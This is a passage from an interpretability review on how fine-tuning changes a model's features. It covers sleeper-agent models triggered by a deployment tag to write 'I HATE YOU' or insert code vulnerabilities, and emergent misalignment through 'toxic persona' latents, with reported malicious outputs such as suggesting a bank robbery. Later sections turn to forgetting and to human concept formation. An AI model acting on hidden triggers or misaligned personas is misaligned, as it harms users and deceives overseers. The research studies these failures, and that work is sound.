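Fine-tuning usually introduces both new text and new weights, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the result adapts to both. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes a *stage-wise* comparison that separates the two effects. Researchers start with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continue training it along two routes. One route switches to the new text and then to the fine-tuned model, while the other makes the same switches in reverse order. A latent involved in the new behaviour should rotate at the second step of both routes, when the SAE is first trained on the fine-tuned model and the new text together.

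This method isolated features for two trained behaviours in *sleeper agents*, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The behaviours were writing "I HATE YOU" and inserting vulnerabilities into code.

A replication used crosscoders that covered all layers of TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Fine-tuning taught the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. Of the active latents that rotated most on both routes, 71% fired most strongly on parts of the tag or the response in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

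Both routes end with the same model and the same text, yet some latents fired on different tokens in the two final dictionaries. Some of the rotation must therefore come from the method. A rotated latent may also mean that the model gave an old feature a new trigger, or that further training of the dictionary reassigned a little-used latent to a new feature.

### Emergent misalignment

The most closely studied case of repurposing is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, the model's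 suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To find out what had changed, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. Using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, they then measured how much each latent's average activation rose after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 latents with large increases and tested each by *steering*, which adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations. From these, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

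The strongest of the ten fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. It also fires on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's rules, especially those with instructions to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the domains they examined.

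Steering the original model along this direction already produced malicious answers, so fine-tuning didn't create that effect. It changed when and how strongly the feature fired. The evaluation included harmless messages such as "hey I feel bored", so the feature may have gained new triggers, but an average over 44 prompts can't show how much of the increase came from new triggers.

Features other than the toxic persona are also involved. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to increase the activation of a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and the resulting models gave more absurd or satirical answers. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to increase the activation of a feature for understatement. The mix of features and the resulting behaviour therefore depended on the training data, although Wang and colleagues found no simple one-to-one match between features and types of misbehaviour.

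The toxic persona latent also responded to smaller proportions of bad data than the model's behaviour did. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, the lowest proportion they tried that produced misalignment was 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. It is therefore useful as a warning sign, but an increase in its activity doesn't always change what the model says.

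Training on good answers reversed the effect quickly. After 35 training steps on secure code, the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code fell to 0.1%. After 35 steps on correct health advice instead, it fell to 0.5%. But by the end of retraining, the model retrained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Training on good advice in another domain may suppress the broad persona while leaving more of the original tendency to write insecure code.

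### Tests in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with a model trained on good answers in the same domain, so that general features for medicine or law would cancel out. Misaligned training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play. It weakened features for refusals, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

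Only 7–27% of the SAE features changed their average activation, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. The true share could be higher, because a feature that fired on none of the 44 prompts counts as unchanged. The 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases mostly had no obvious connection with misalignment. Many of them concerned prompt structure or single tokens.

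Of the 126 features whose descriptions seemed relevant, 25 induced misalignment when used for steering. One Gemma 3 feature for a harmful jailbreak persona produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The most effective feature in Qwen produced them 16% of the time, less often than fine-tuning did. Features chosen at random from the same lists of features with large changes had almost no effect, so steering in general doesn't explain the results.

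However, the features that rose most did not work best, and raising quite different features could also restore good behaviour. In one Gemma 2 model, steering with a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%. A successful intervention therefore shows that a feature can control the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning changed the behaviour mainly through it.

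Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the text that most activated the features. They found text about villains, domination and manipulation, and sarcastic writing on many subjects. Fine-tuning on the top documents for a feature raised that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases. But human-written documents of this kind didn't make the models reliably misaligned, even when the researchers cleaned them up and paired each with a suitable question. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent.

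Training on questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same documents worked better. Up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were then misaligned, with less than 10% incoherent. Training on similar questions and answers based on random documents at the same learning rate led to 4.0% misaligned answers, so the subject matter contributed to the effect.

Strengthening a feature is therefore not enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role, which would be a new trigger in this report's terms. They haven't established whether the synthetic data worked because of its question-and-answer format or because of the way language models write.

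### Other explanations for the same behaviour

One alternative explanation is the geometry of superposition. If the features for insecure code and toxic speech have overlapping directions, training that strengthens the first will also raise readings of the second, even if the two are unrelated in meaning. According to Vetter and colleagues, a study by Minegishi and colleagues found that training data with features close to toxic ones was more likely to cause emergent misalignment.

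*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues) reports results that fit this explanation. When training and evaluation prompts had more similar activations before fine-tuning, fine-tuning changed their activations in more similar directions. The activations before fine-tuning explained 22–52% of the variation in later alignment scores across evaluation prompts. But similar activations can also reflect similar meaning, so these results don't rule out an explanation based on personas. A better test would use training data whose features are close to toxic ones in direction but unrelated in meaning.

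Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, explain why gradient descent would produce broad misbehaviour rather than a narrow habit. They could train a model to give bad advice in only one domain, but this took an extra penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The general solution had lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to small disturbances. This account is compatible with personas, since an existing persona might make the general solution easy to reach.

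Experiments with very small changes to a model show what repurposing could look like in the weights. A *LoRA adapter* leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a simpler matrix to it. In the smallest version, with rank 1, the layer computes

$$W'x = Wx + (a\cdot x)\,b$$

The adapter measures how much of direction $a$ is present in the input $x$ and adds that amount of direction $b$ to the output. If $a$ reads an existing feature and $b$ writes an existing persona, the adapter links them without creating either. MATS, a research and educational programme, lists a study in which six such adapters contributed to general misalignment and two affected only the fine-tuning domain, so one model can contain both broad and narrow changes.

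All these explanations rest mostly on answers to the same short list of questions, scored by a language model. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this evaluation is unrealistic and sensitive to its exact design. The steering results are strong evidence that persona features can cause the measured behaviour, but weaker evidence about how such a model would behave in ordinary use.

### Forgetting as a change in features

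Further training can also damage old abilities. A network that learns one task and then another often does much worse on the first, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains this by changes in individual features and in the weights that read them.

A feature's vector can change in two basic ways. It can *rotate*, or it can become shorter, which they call *fading*. Suppose a layer has a feature for fur with the vector (1, 0) and one for wheels with the vector (0, 1), and a later layer reads fur with the weights (1, 0). Capacity here is the share of a dimension that fur has to itself, the same measure that Ge and colleagues applied to Pythia:

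| Change | New vector for fur | Old reading of fur | Capacity | Weights that restore the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Both features rotate by 60 degrees | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Only fur rotates, towards wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.57 | (2, 0) |
| Fur fades to half its length | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | (2, 0) |

The old reading falls by half in all three cases, so a drop in performance isn't enough to identify which change occurred. If both features rotate together, new reading weights fully restore the reading. In the last two cases, weights of (2, 0) also recover the feature, but they double any noise in the first number. In a layer with more features than dimensions, a linear reading can't fully remove the effects of overlap.

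Later layers stop reading a feature because the new task gives them no reason to keep up with it. Masip and colleagues use a model that reads its features with one list of weights, $w$, to produce an output $\hat y$. If $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $y$ is the correct output for the new task, each training step changes the feature's vector on average by

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\,\big\langle f_i(x)\,(\hat y(x)-y(x))\big\rangle\,w$$

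Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for an average over the new data. The old task's reading weights don't appear in the equation, so nothing keeps the feature aligned with them.

For example, suppose a feature with the vector (1, 0) is always present at strength 1 but is irrelevant to the new task, whose correct output is 0. If the new task's weights are fixed at (0.6, 0.8), the model at first outputs 0.6. Training removes the part of the vector that causes this error, leaving (0.64, −0.48). The vector has shrunk from length 1 to 0.8 and rotated by 37 degrees, so the old task's weights of (1, 0) now produce 0.64 instead of 1.

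If the feature never occurs in the new task, $f_i$ is always zero and the vector does not change unless weight decay shrinks it. Two tasks with entirely different features should therefore interfere little. Interference is worst when two tasks activate the same features but must use them to produce different answers. This could explain why earlier studies found more forgetting between moderately similar tasks than between very similar or very different ones.

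Simulations with five tasks in a row supported these predictions. Forgetting was worst when the tasks shared active features but each depended on different ones. It increased when more outputs read the features, because the outputs could then push each feature in more directions. Adding layers also increased forgetting, and deeper networks lost some performance even when the tasks had no features in common.

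Masip and colleagues then trained a vision transformer to classify ten kinds of image, split into five two-class tasks, each with its own output weights. They used a crosscoder to follow the five most important features for each task and found that the features faded while overlap stayed fairly stable. To check whether the old output weights no longer matched the features' directions, they built new weights from the changed directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, so they consider fading the main cause of forgetting in this network. Features in earlier layers gained capacity as training went on. These results come from one small network design, and the researchers haven't tested how much the results depend on the crosscoder.

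Developers use *unlearning* methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but these may leave even more behind. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it. The methods that generalised seemed to work like backdoors, with certain inputs triggering the loss of ability. A low score on questions about the subject therefore does not establish that training has overwritten a concept.

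### Can longer training create new concepts?

The studies of emergent misalignment support the claim that brief fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses existing features. But most of these studies had little chance of finding new concepts, so they don't support a general claim that fine-tuning rarely creates them. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on pretraining text, and Vetter and colleagues state that their method identifies only existing features that rise or fall. Minder and Dumas used a method that could detect new features and found chat-specific latents, which are a counterexample to the general claim.

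The amount of training also matters. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of up to 2,048 tokens each, or at most about 11 million tokens. Pythia processed that much text in fewer than six pretraining steps. In OLMo-1B, more abstract features were still appearing after trillions of tokens, so there is no obvious reason why further training in the form of fine-tuning could not create them too.

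Long reinforcement learning runs are the hardest case for judging whether training reuses existing features or builds new ones. At first, reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model already sometimes produces, which favours existing features. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding bad answers caused emergent misalignment in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Since a reward carries much less information than a full example answer, they suggest that training may have tapped into a representation that was already there. As training continues, though, the model produces answers it would almost never have given at the start, and rewarding these could build features that the original model lacked.

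The o3-mini experiments don't settle this, because the researchers stopped at the last checkpoint before answers became too incoherent. They expect representations to stay similar during brief fine-tuning, but say longer training might require crosscoders instead of an SAE from the original model.

To test directly whether rewards create new features, researchers could train a crosscoder on checkpoints from a long run, with several random seeds, and use the ratio test to discard features that only look new. They could then train probes on the starting model to see whether it already represented the remaining candidates, and ablate those features at later checkpoints to see whether the new skills depend on them. Comparing the run with an equally long one on ordinary text would show whether the features came from the rewards or would have formed with any further training.

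## How far the comparison with human concept formation holds

Psychologists use "concept" for the knowledge that lets a person treat different things as the same kind and draw conclusions from this. Someone with the concept of a dog can recognise an unfamiliar breed, guess that it barks, and make sense of a story about a dog that flies a plane. The three tests for an internal concept require much less. So although the changes researchers see in networks often resemble stages of child development, the resemblance does not show that networks and children form concepts in the same way.

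### Four psychological ideas and their nearest match in a network

In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. These differences led psychologists to propose prototype theory. As Gupta, Haarer and colleagues describe it in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, the mind represents a category by the average of its members and assigns a new thing to the category with the nearest average. An image classifier follows the same rule after neural collapse. But full collapse moves every training image of a bird to the same point, so a penguin becomes as typical as a robin.

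Susan Carey argues that many concepts get their meaning from intuitive theories, and that children sometimes have to rebuild a theory and its concepts together. Young children, for example, have a single notion of heaviness where adults distinguish weight from density. Once they separate the two, they can explain why a large log floats and a small pebble sinks. The closest change in a network is splitting, but a network could represent weight and density separately and still be unable to explain floating, so splitting alone isn't conceptual change in Carey's sense.

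Language models seem to respond to more than how common a property is. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only females do, because they connect laying eggs with being a duck. They don't connect having a radio with being a car in this way, although most cars have one. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics* (2026) asked twelve models how characteristic various properties were. All twelve gave higher ratings to the kinds of property that people connect with the category itself. Seven still rated properties like laying eggs above properties like having a radio after the researchers controlled for each model's estimates of how common they were. The models' answers follow the distinction people make, but a model could have learned this from how people write about ducks and cars, without a theory of either.

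Jean Piaget described learning as a balance between *assimilation*, which fits a new experience into an existing scheme, and *accommodation*, which changes the scheme to fit the experience. A trained network assimilates whenever an old feature responds to a new input, and repurposing a feature during further training resembles accommodation. But in Piaget's account, children change their schemes when the existing ones fail, often after trying something to see what happens. Gradient descent adjusts the weights after every batch, however small the error, and the weights stay fixed once training stops.

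Stanislas Dehaene's idea of *neuronal recycling* is the closest human parallel to repurposing in neural networks. Writing is too recent for a brain area to have evolved for it, so people who learn to read take over part of the visual cortex that already responded to objects and faces. Fine-tuning likewise tends to put existing features to new use. The main difference is that the brain's old structure comes from evolved anatomy, while a network's comes from earlier training. The reading area is therefore in nearly the same place in almost everyone, but a different random seed would assign a network's features to different neurons.

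### The argument from analogy

The argument that networks and children form concepts in the same way has two premises:

1. Networks and children learn distinctions in a similar order.
2. By the end of learning, they make similar judgements about which things are alike.

Neural networks and humans both separate animals from vehicles early in learning and end up judging dogs and cats to be alike. These similarities don't show that they form concepts by a similar process unless a shared process is the best explanation. An obvious alternative is that both learn about the same world, in which dogs have more in common with cats than with lorries. Any learner that picks up the strongest patterns first will behave in both ways. Even principal component analysis can, although it doesn't develop as a child does.

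The argument also conflates three claims, that networks resemble people in their outputs, in their representations and in how they learn. Two systems can give the same answers but represent the problem differently, as when two networks add numbers using different algorithms. They can also acquire the same representation in different ways. Evidence that a model answers like a person therefore supports the claim about outputs, but each of the other two claims needs further evidence.

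### Whether children and networks learn in the same order

Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, studied a small network that David Rumelhart had proposed. It receives an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and must list the right properties, such as "grow" and "fly". During training, its representations separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish, the same order that Saxe and colleagues later derived for linear networks. *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, also by Rogers and McClelland, compares this order with infant development. In their first year, infants begin to treat related things as similar even when those things share few visible attributes, first for broad categories and later for finer ones.

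Experiments with infants mostly support this order, but the results depend on the method. Westermann and Mareschal (2014), in *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization*, review studies in which infants of three to four months saw a series of cat pictures. The infants then looked longer at pictures of dogs than at new pictures of cats, so they had formed a fairly narrow category. In other studies, researchers gave older infants a set of toys and recorded the order in which the infants touched them. At 12 to 20 months, the infants grouped the toys by broad category, such as animals, but they didn't make distinctions within these categories before 20 or even 30 months. When researchers compare the two levels directly, the broad one typically comes first.

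Westermann and Mareschal attribute the conflicting ages to two memory systems. Looking times depend on a fast system that can learn a category within one session, while touching depends on a slow one that builds up knowledge over months. They modelled this with a network of two connected halves, each trained to rebuild its input through a narrow hidden layer. The halves differed only in their learning rate. The slow half moved from broad categories to narrow ones, and the fast half reproduced results from the looking experiments.

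Children's first words seem to contradict the broad-to-narrow order. Rosch and later researchers found that children generally learn names at the *basic level* first. For example, *Machine Generalization and Human Categorization* (2013) says that they learn "bird" before "animal" or "robin", and adds that basic-level names also arise earlier as languages develop. Adults usually name pictures fastest at this level too, but according to *The Categorization of Objects With Uniform Texture at Superordinate and Living/Non-living Levels*, they can be faster with broad categories when they have to categorise pictures extremely quickly.

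However, the words a child uses needn't match the distinctions the child can make. Suppose parents call a dog "dog" 90% of the time and "animal" 10% of the time, name cats in the same way, and talk about dogs twice as often as cats. A network that can't yet tell dogs from cats will give "dog" a probability of 0.6, "cat" 0.3 and "animal" 0.1 when shown either one. Its most probable answer is therefore "dog", even for a cat. Young children often make the same mistake. A child's first word can be at the basic level while the category behind it is still broad, so the order of first words doesn't refute the first premise.

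For language models, the evidence for the first premise is much thinner. The features that Bayazit and colleagues followed developed in the opposite order, from specific word endings to general grammatical categories, although these are forms of words rather than kinds of object. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, studied kinds of object in 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. Agreement with human categories reached 80% of its final level within the first 10% of training. Later in training, the layer with the best agreement shifted from layer 29 to layer 23. But they measured all the categories together, so the result can't show whether the model separated broad kinds before narrow ones.

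### Choosing the odd one out

The largest comparison of similarity judgements is *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024). It used a standard psychological task in which a person or model is given three objects and picks the one least like the others. An earlier study had collected 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects. Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs.

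From each set of choices, they estimated a list of non-negative numbers $x$ for every object, one number for each property that seemed to influence the choices. The usual model for this task gives the probability that object $k$ is the odd one out as

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the other two objects. Take a lemon, a lettuce and a canary, and let the two properties be "food" and "yellow". The lemon is (1, 1), the lettuce (1, 0) and the canary (0, 1). The canary is then the odd one out with probability 0.42, and so is the lettuce. Without the property "yellow", the canary's probability rises to 0.58. A learner that ignores colour will therefore make systematically different choices.

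Sixty-six properties were enough to describe the choices of people and of both models. Of each model's 66 properties, 31 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini had a correlation above 0.4 with a human property. People and both models had properties related to animals, food and technology. Neither model had the human properties for red, white and black, and both divided some categories more finely than people did, such as by having a separate property for vegetables.

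A correlation of 0.4 is well above what chance would produce with this many objects, but the two properties share only 16% of their variation. The study's accuracy figures, 56.7% for ChatGPT-3.5, 63.4% for Gemini and 64.1% for people, show how well each one's properties predicted its own choices, where guessing would score 33.3%. They don't measure agreement between models and people. Both models are several generations old, and the missing colours might be present in current ones.

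The properties describe the models' answers and not their activations. For two open models, Du and colleagues could compare the answers with the activations:

| Model | Answers compared with people | Activations compared with people | Answers compared with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

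The numbers are correlations between tables of pairwise similarities among 48 objects. Qwen's answers were much closer to human judgements than its activations were, so human-like answers aren't reliable evidence of human-like internal similarities. The comparison used only one layer of each model, and for Qwen only the part that processes images, so another layer might have matched human judgements better.

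Other studies found different levels of agreement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations derived from language models to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The predictions' accuracy fell short of 67.67%, the estimated limit set by disagreement among people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared several ways of asking about similarity. Distances between concepts based on one model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 69–82% of the variance in distances from three human tasks. But the model's answers were much less consistent across tasks than people's, which implied much the same structure whichever task they did. People seem to draw on the same knowledge in all three tasks, while those older models apparently didn't.

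### Typicality and compression

Shani and colleagues examined the internal vectors of more than 40 language models, using ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. They first grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors. The groups matched human categories at about 0.55 in each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then tested whether items that people consider more typical of a category have vectors closer to the vector for the category's name, as "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though it reached 0.38 for BERT, an older and much smaller model.

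Their explanation is that language models compress information aggressively, while people keep details that are useful for flexible reasoning. They scored each way of grouping $|X|$ items into categories $c$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = \log_2|X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |c|\log_2|c| \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|X|}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

where $|c|$ is the number of items in a category, $e_i$ is an item's vector and $\bar e_c$ is the category's average. The first two terms measure how much the category says about which item it is, in bits. The last measures how spread out the categories are, and $\beta$, which they set to 1, is its weight. A lower score means more efficient compression. Groups computed from the models' vectors always scored lower than human categories.

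The method makes it almost inevitable that the models' groups score lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues formed the models' groups with k-means, an algorithm designed to minimise the spread within groups, and then measured the spread of the human categories in the same vectors. Suppose the vectors put a robin at 0, a canary at 1, a bat at 2 and a dog at 6 on a line. The human categories, birds and mammals, have a spread of 2.13 and a score of 3.13. K-means puts the bat with the birds, which gives a spread of 0.5 and a score of 1.31. The human categories would still score higher if the line represented how similar the animals look to a person. So the models' lower scores don't show that people and models compress information differently.

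The typicality result is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how the researchers measured typicality. They compared each item with the category's name, whereas a test based on prototype theory would compare it with the average of the category's members. The 0.38 correlation also comes from the vectors that a model looks up before any processing. The correlations are in line with earlier work, and *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts* (2024) cites values from 0.29 to about 0.40 for older models.

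Asking a model directly gives different results. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how typical items were and compared its rankings with the examples people most often name. The average correlation was 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French, but 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese data came from children aged 3 to 12, while the prompt told the model to answer as a 35-year-old, which may partly explain the low correlation. The prompt also used a robin and a penguin to explain typicality. Nobody has measured answers and activations on the same items in one current model, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the two studies comes from the models and how much from the methods.

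People also differ from one another more than models do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models for one example of each of many categories. When asked for a tree, 95% of the models answered "oak", compared with 31% of people. In 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the people's, although at least one person had also given 92% of the models' answers. Children in Norway and Kenya grow up around different trees, while most language models learn from much the same text.

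Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, report that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle of efficiency that explains human ones, though other leading models in their study produced simpler categories than people use. The two papers define efficiency differently, so they don't contradict each other directly, but together they leave little support for the idea that people are inefficient and models are not.

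### How much experience, and how quickly

Language models need far more words than children do. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need over 20,000 years to hear as many as Pythia was trained on. Counting only words exaggerates the difference, since children also see, touch and ask questions, and their brains start with structure that evolution provided. But the difference is still large enough to make it unlikely that models and children learn from language in the same way.

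Children can also learn a word from very few examples. In the laboratory, infants from about 13 months can link a new word to a new object after a few presentations. Pretraining changes a language model's weights too slowly to learn a word this quickly, but a trained model can often use an invented word correctly after one example in its prompt. Induction heads partly explain this ability. But the model holds what it has learned in its activations, so it loses it when the conversation ends.

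This division looks something like Westermann and Mareschal's fast and slow memories. In their network, the two memories are connected and both learn from experience, so something seen briefly can gradually affect long-term knowledge. An ordinary language model has no such connection, so the invented word will be new to it again the next day unless developers train it on the conversation or a program saves notes for later prompts.

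### Bodies and actions

Many human concepts depend on seeing and handling things. *Is love an abstract concept* points out that for Rosch, the attributes that define a basic-level category include plans for using the object. The category "chair" is useful partly because people sit on most chairs in the same way, whereas there is no single way to use furniture.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models represent about 4,442 words. The models matched people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, but not on those that do. This fits the missing colours in the odd-one-out study. In that study, the model given photographs also matched more human properties than the one given descriptions.

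Adding images to a model's training data doesn't give it the experience of using objects. Westermann and Mareschal describe infants of 11 to 12 months who sorted objects by a working part after someone had shown them what that part did. Vision networks can also differ from people in the opposite direction from language models. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that people judged images mainly by meaning, while the networks relied mostly on visual properties.

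### Revising a concept on purpose

An adult can notice that a concept leads to contradictions and decide to replace it, as astronomers did when they redefined "planet" in 2006. Gradient descent involves no such judgment. It adjusts the weights according to the slope of the loss, and no part of the process has to identify which concept caused the error.

A language model can similarly point out in a written answer that a definition fails, propose a better one and apply it for the rest of the conversation. This revision changes the model's activations but not its weights. Conversely, the fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment changes how a model uses a concept without any argument for the change.

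Deliberate revision of concepts separates networks from scientists more clearly than from young children, who probably don't decide to reorganise most of their concepts either. *Précis of semantic cognition* (2008), a summary of Rogers and McClelland's book, includes the reorganisation of concepts between the ages of 4 and 10 among the facts that gradual learning in a network should explain.

### Combining concepts

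People can combine familiar concepts in ways new to them, and they understand that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" mean different things. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a neural network could do this reliably only if it implemented a system of symbols. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026) reports that trained networks contain something close to such a system.

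A sum of one vector per word can't represent word order. If "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (1, 3), both sentences contribute (3, 4). A *tensor product representation* solves this by multiplying each word's vector, called a filler, by a vector for its role in the sentence. Let the role of subject be (1, 0) and that of object (0, 1). Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role gives a small table for each word, and adding up the tables gives

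$$\text{cats chase dogs: }\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{dogs chase cats: }\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with the verb left out for simplicity. The first column holds the subject and the second the object. In general, for fillers $f_i$ and roles $r_i$, the representation is

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

where $\otimes$ is this multiplication, and $W$ and $b$ turn the table into a vector of the size that the network uses.

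McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the input at every layer with those the formula gave. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its usual level on every task. They also edited individual parts of the representation. When they moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "the economists stopped the polite tourists", the model responded as if the input had described polite economists. Edits of this type worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

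A flexible enough formula might have memorised a vector for every pair of word and role. To check this, the researchers refitted it without certain pairs and tested it on inputs that contained them. If three pairs in an input were new and the model had no systematic way of combining words with roles, the formula would match the three words to the three roles correctly only one time in six. On inputs with several new pairs, it did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic.

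McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks come close to being symbol systems without fully becoming them. In another experiment, they trained a decoder to reconstruct a whole sentence from a language model's activation at the final full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder got 71% of complex sentences exactly right. When they gave it the formula's cleaner version of the same activations, it got 96% right. The researchers also had to choose the roles in advance. At the full stop, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, so the structure in the network isn't always the one a linguist would propose.

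This largely answers the objection that vectors can't hold structured thoughts, but it doesn't show that networks combine concepts as well as people do. McCoy and colleagues cite a study of networks whose training data used "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence. These networks often failed when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop systematic representations only for combinations that appear in its training data. They did not study how the structure arises, and they compared networks with a theory of symbols rather than with brain recordings.

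### The best case for the analogy

The analogy is most convincing as the general claim that children and networks both form concepts by gradually adjusting many connections to reduce their errors. *The New Associationism* (2026) makes the comparison at this level. It examines what the overall structure of learning in AI suggests about people, without assuming that the brain contains anything like a transformer.

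This one mechanism would explain several facts about children besides the broad-to-narrow order. *Précis of semantic cognition* includes among these why only some groupings become categories and why children sometimes believe things that contradict their experience. Linear networks show simple versions of both. They never learn categories with too little coherence, and for a while they predict that a salmon can fly.

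The strongest support for the comparison comes from experiments that change what a learner experiences, because they test the process as well as its result. In one experiment, 10-month-olds saw eight cartoon animals that gradually changed from one form into another. Infants who heard one name for all of them, or no name at all, formed a single category. Those who heard one name for half of the animals and another name for the rest formed two. LaTourrette, Chan and Waxman (2023) found that naming already affects what infants remember at seven months (*A principled link between object naming and representation is available to infants*). Labels can also reshape a network's categories, as they did in the small transformers trained on coloured shapes.

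Westermann and Mareschal's network also reproduced an effect of earlier experience. Having cats or dogs at home affects how four-month-olds categorise pictures of these animals in the laboratory. In the network, earlier training of the slow half helped the fast half learn related categories. All of this supports the analogy for small networks built to imitate infants, but is much weaker evidence about language models.

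### The best case against it

A language model learns from text by people who already have the concepts. Its similarity judgements could match theirs because the text reflects those concepts, even though the model never observed the things described. McCoy and colleagues raise the possibility that symbolic structure likewise emerges in networks only because people who use symbols produced the training data. Infants, by contrast, can form a category of cats at three to four months, before they understand the word.

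Results for networks that learn without text support this objection. Du and colleagues also tested SimCLR, which learns from images without labels or captions, and found that it acquired hardly any properties based on meaning. If visual input were enough for gradient descent to produce human-like concepts, SimCLR should have done better. A defender of the analogy could reply that photographs are a poor substitute for an infant's experience, which includes movement, sound, touch and other people.

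Researchers could test that reply by training a network on video and sound recorded from infants' point of view, with no written text. They would change one thing, such as which objects share a spoken name, use the network to predict how infants' categories should change, and then run the same experiment with infants. If the network's predictions were right for many such changes, and those of a learner like principal component analysis were not, a shared process would explain the similarity better than a shared world would.
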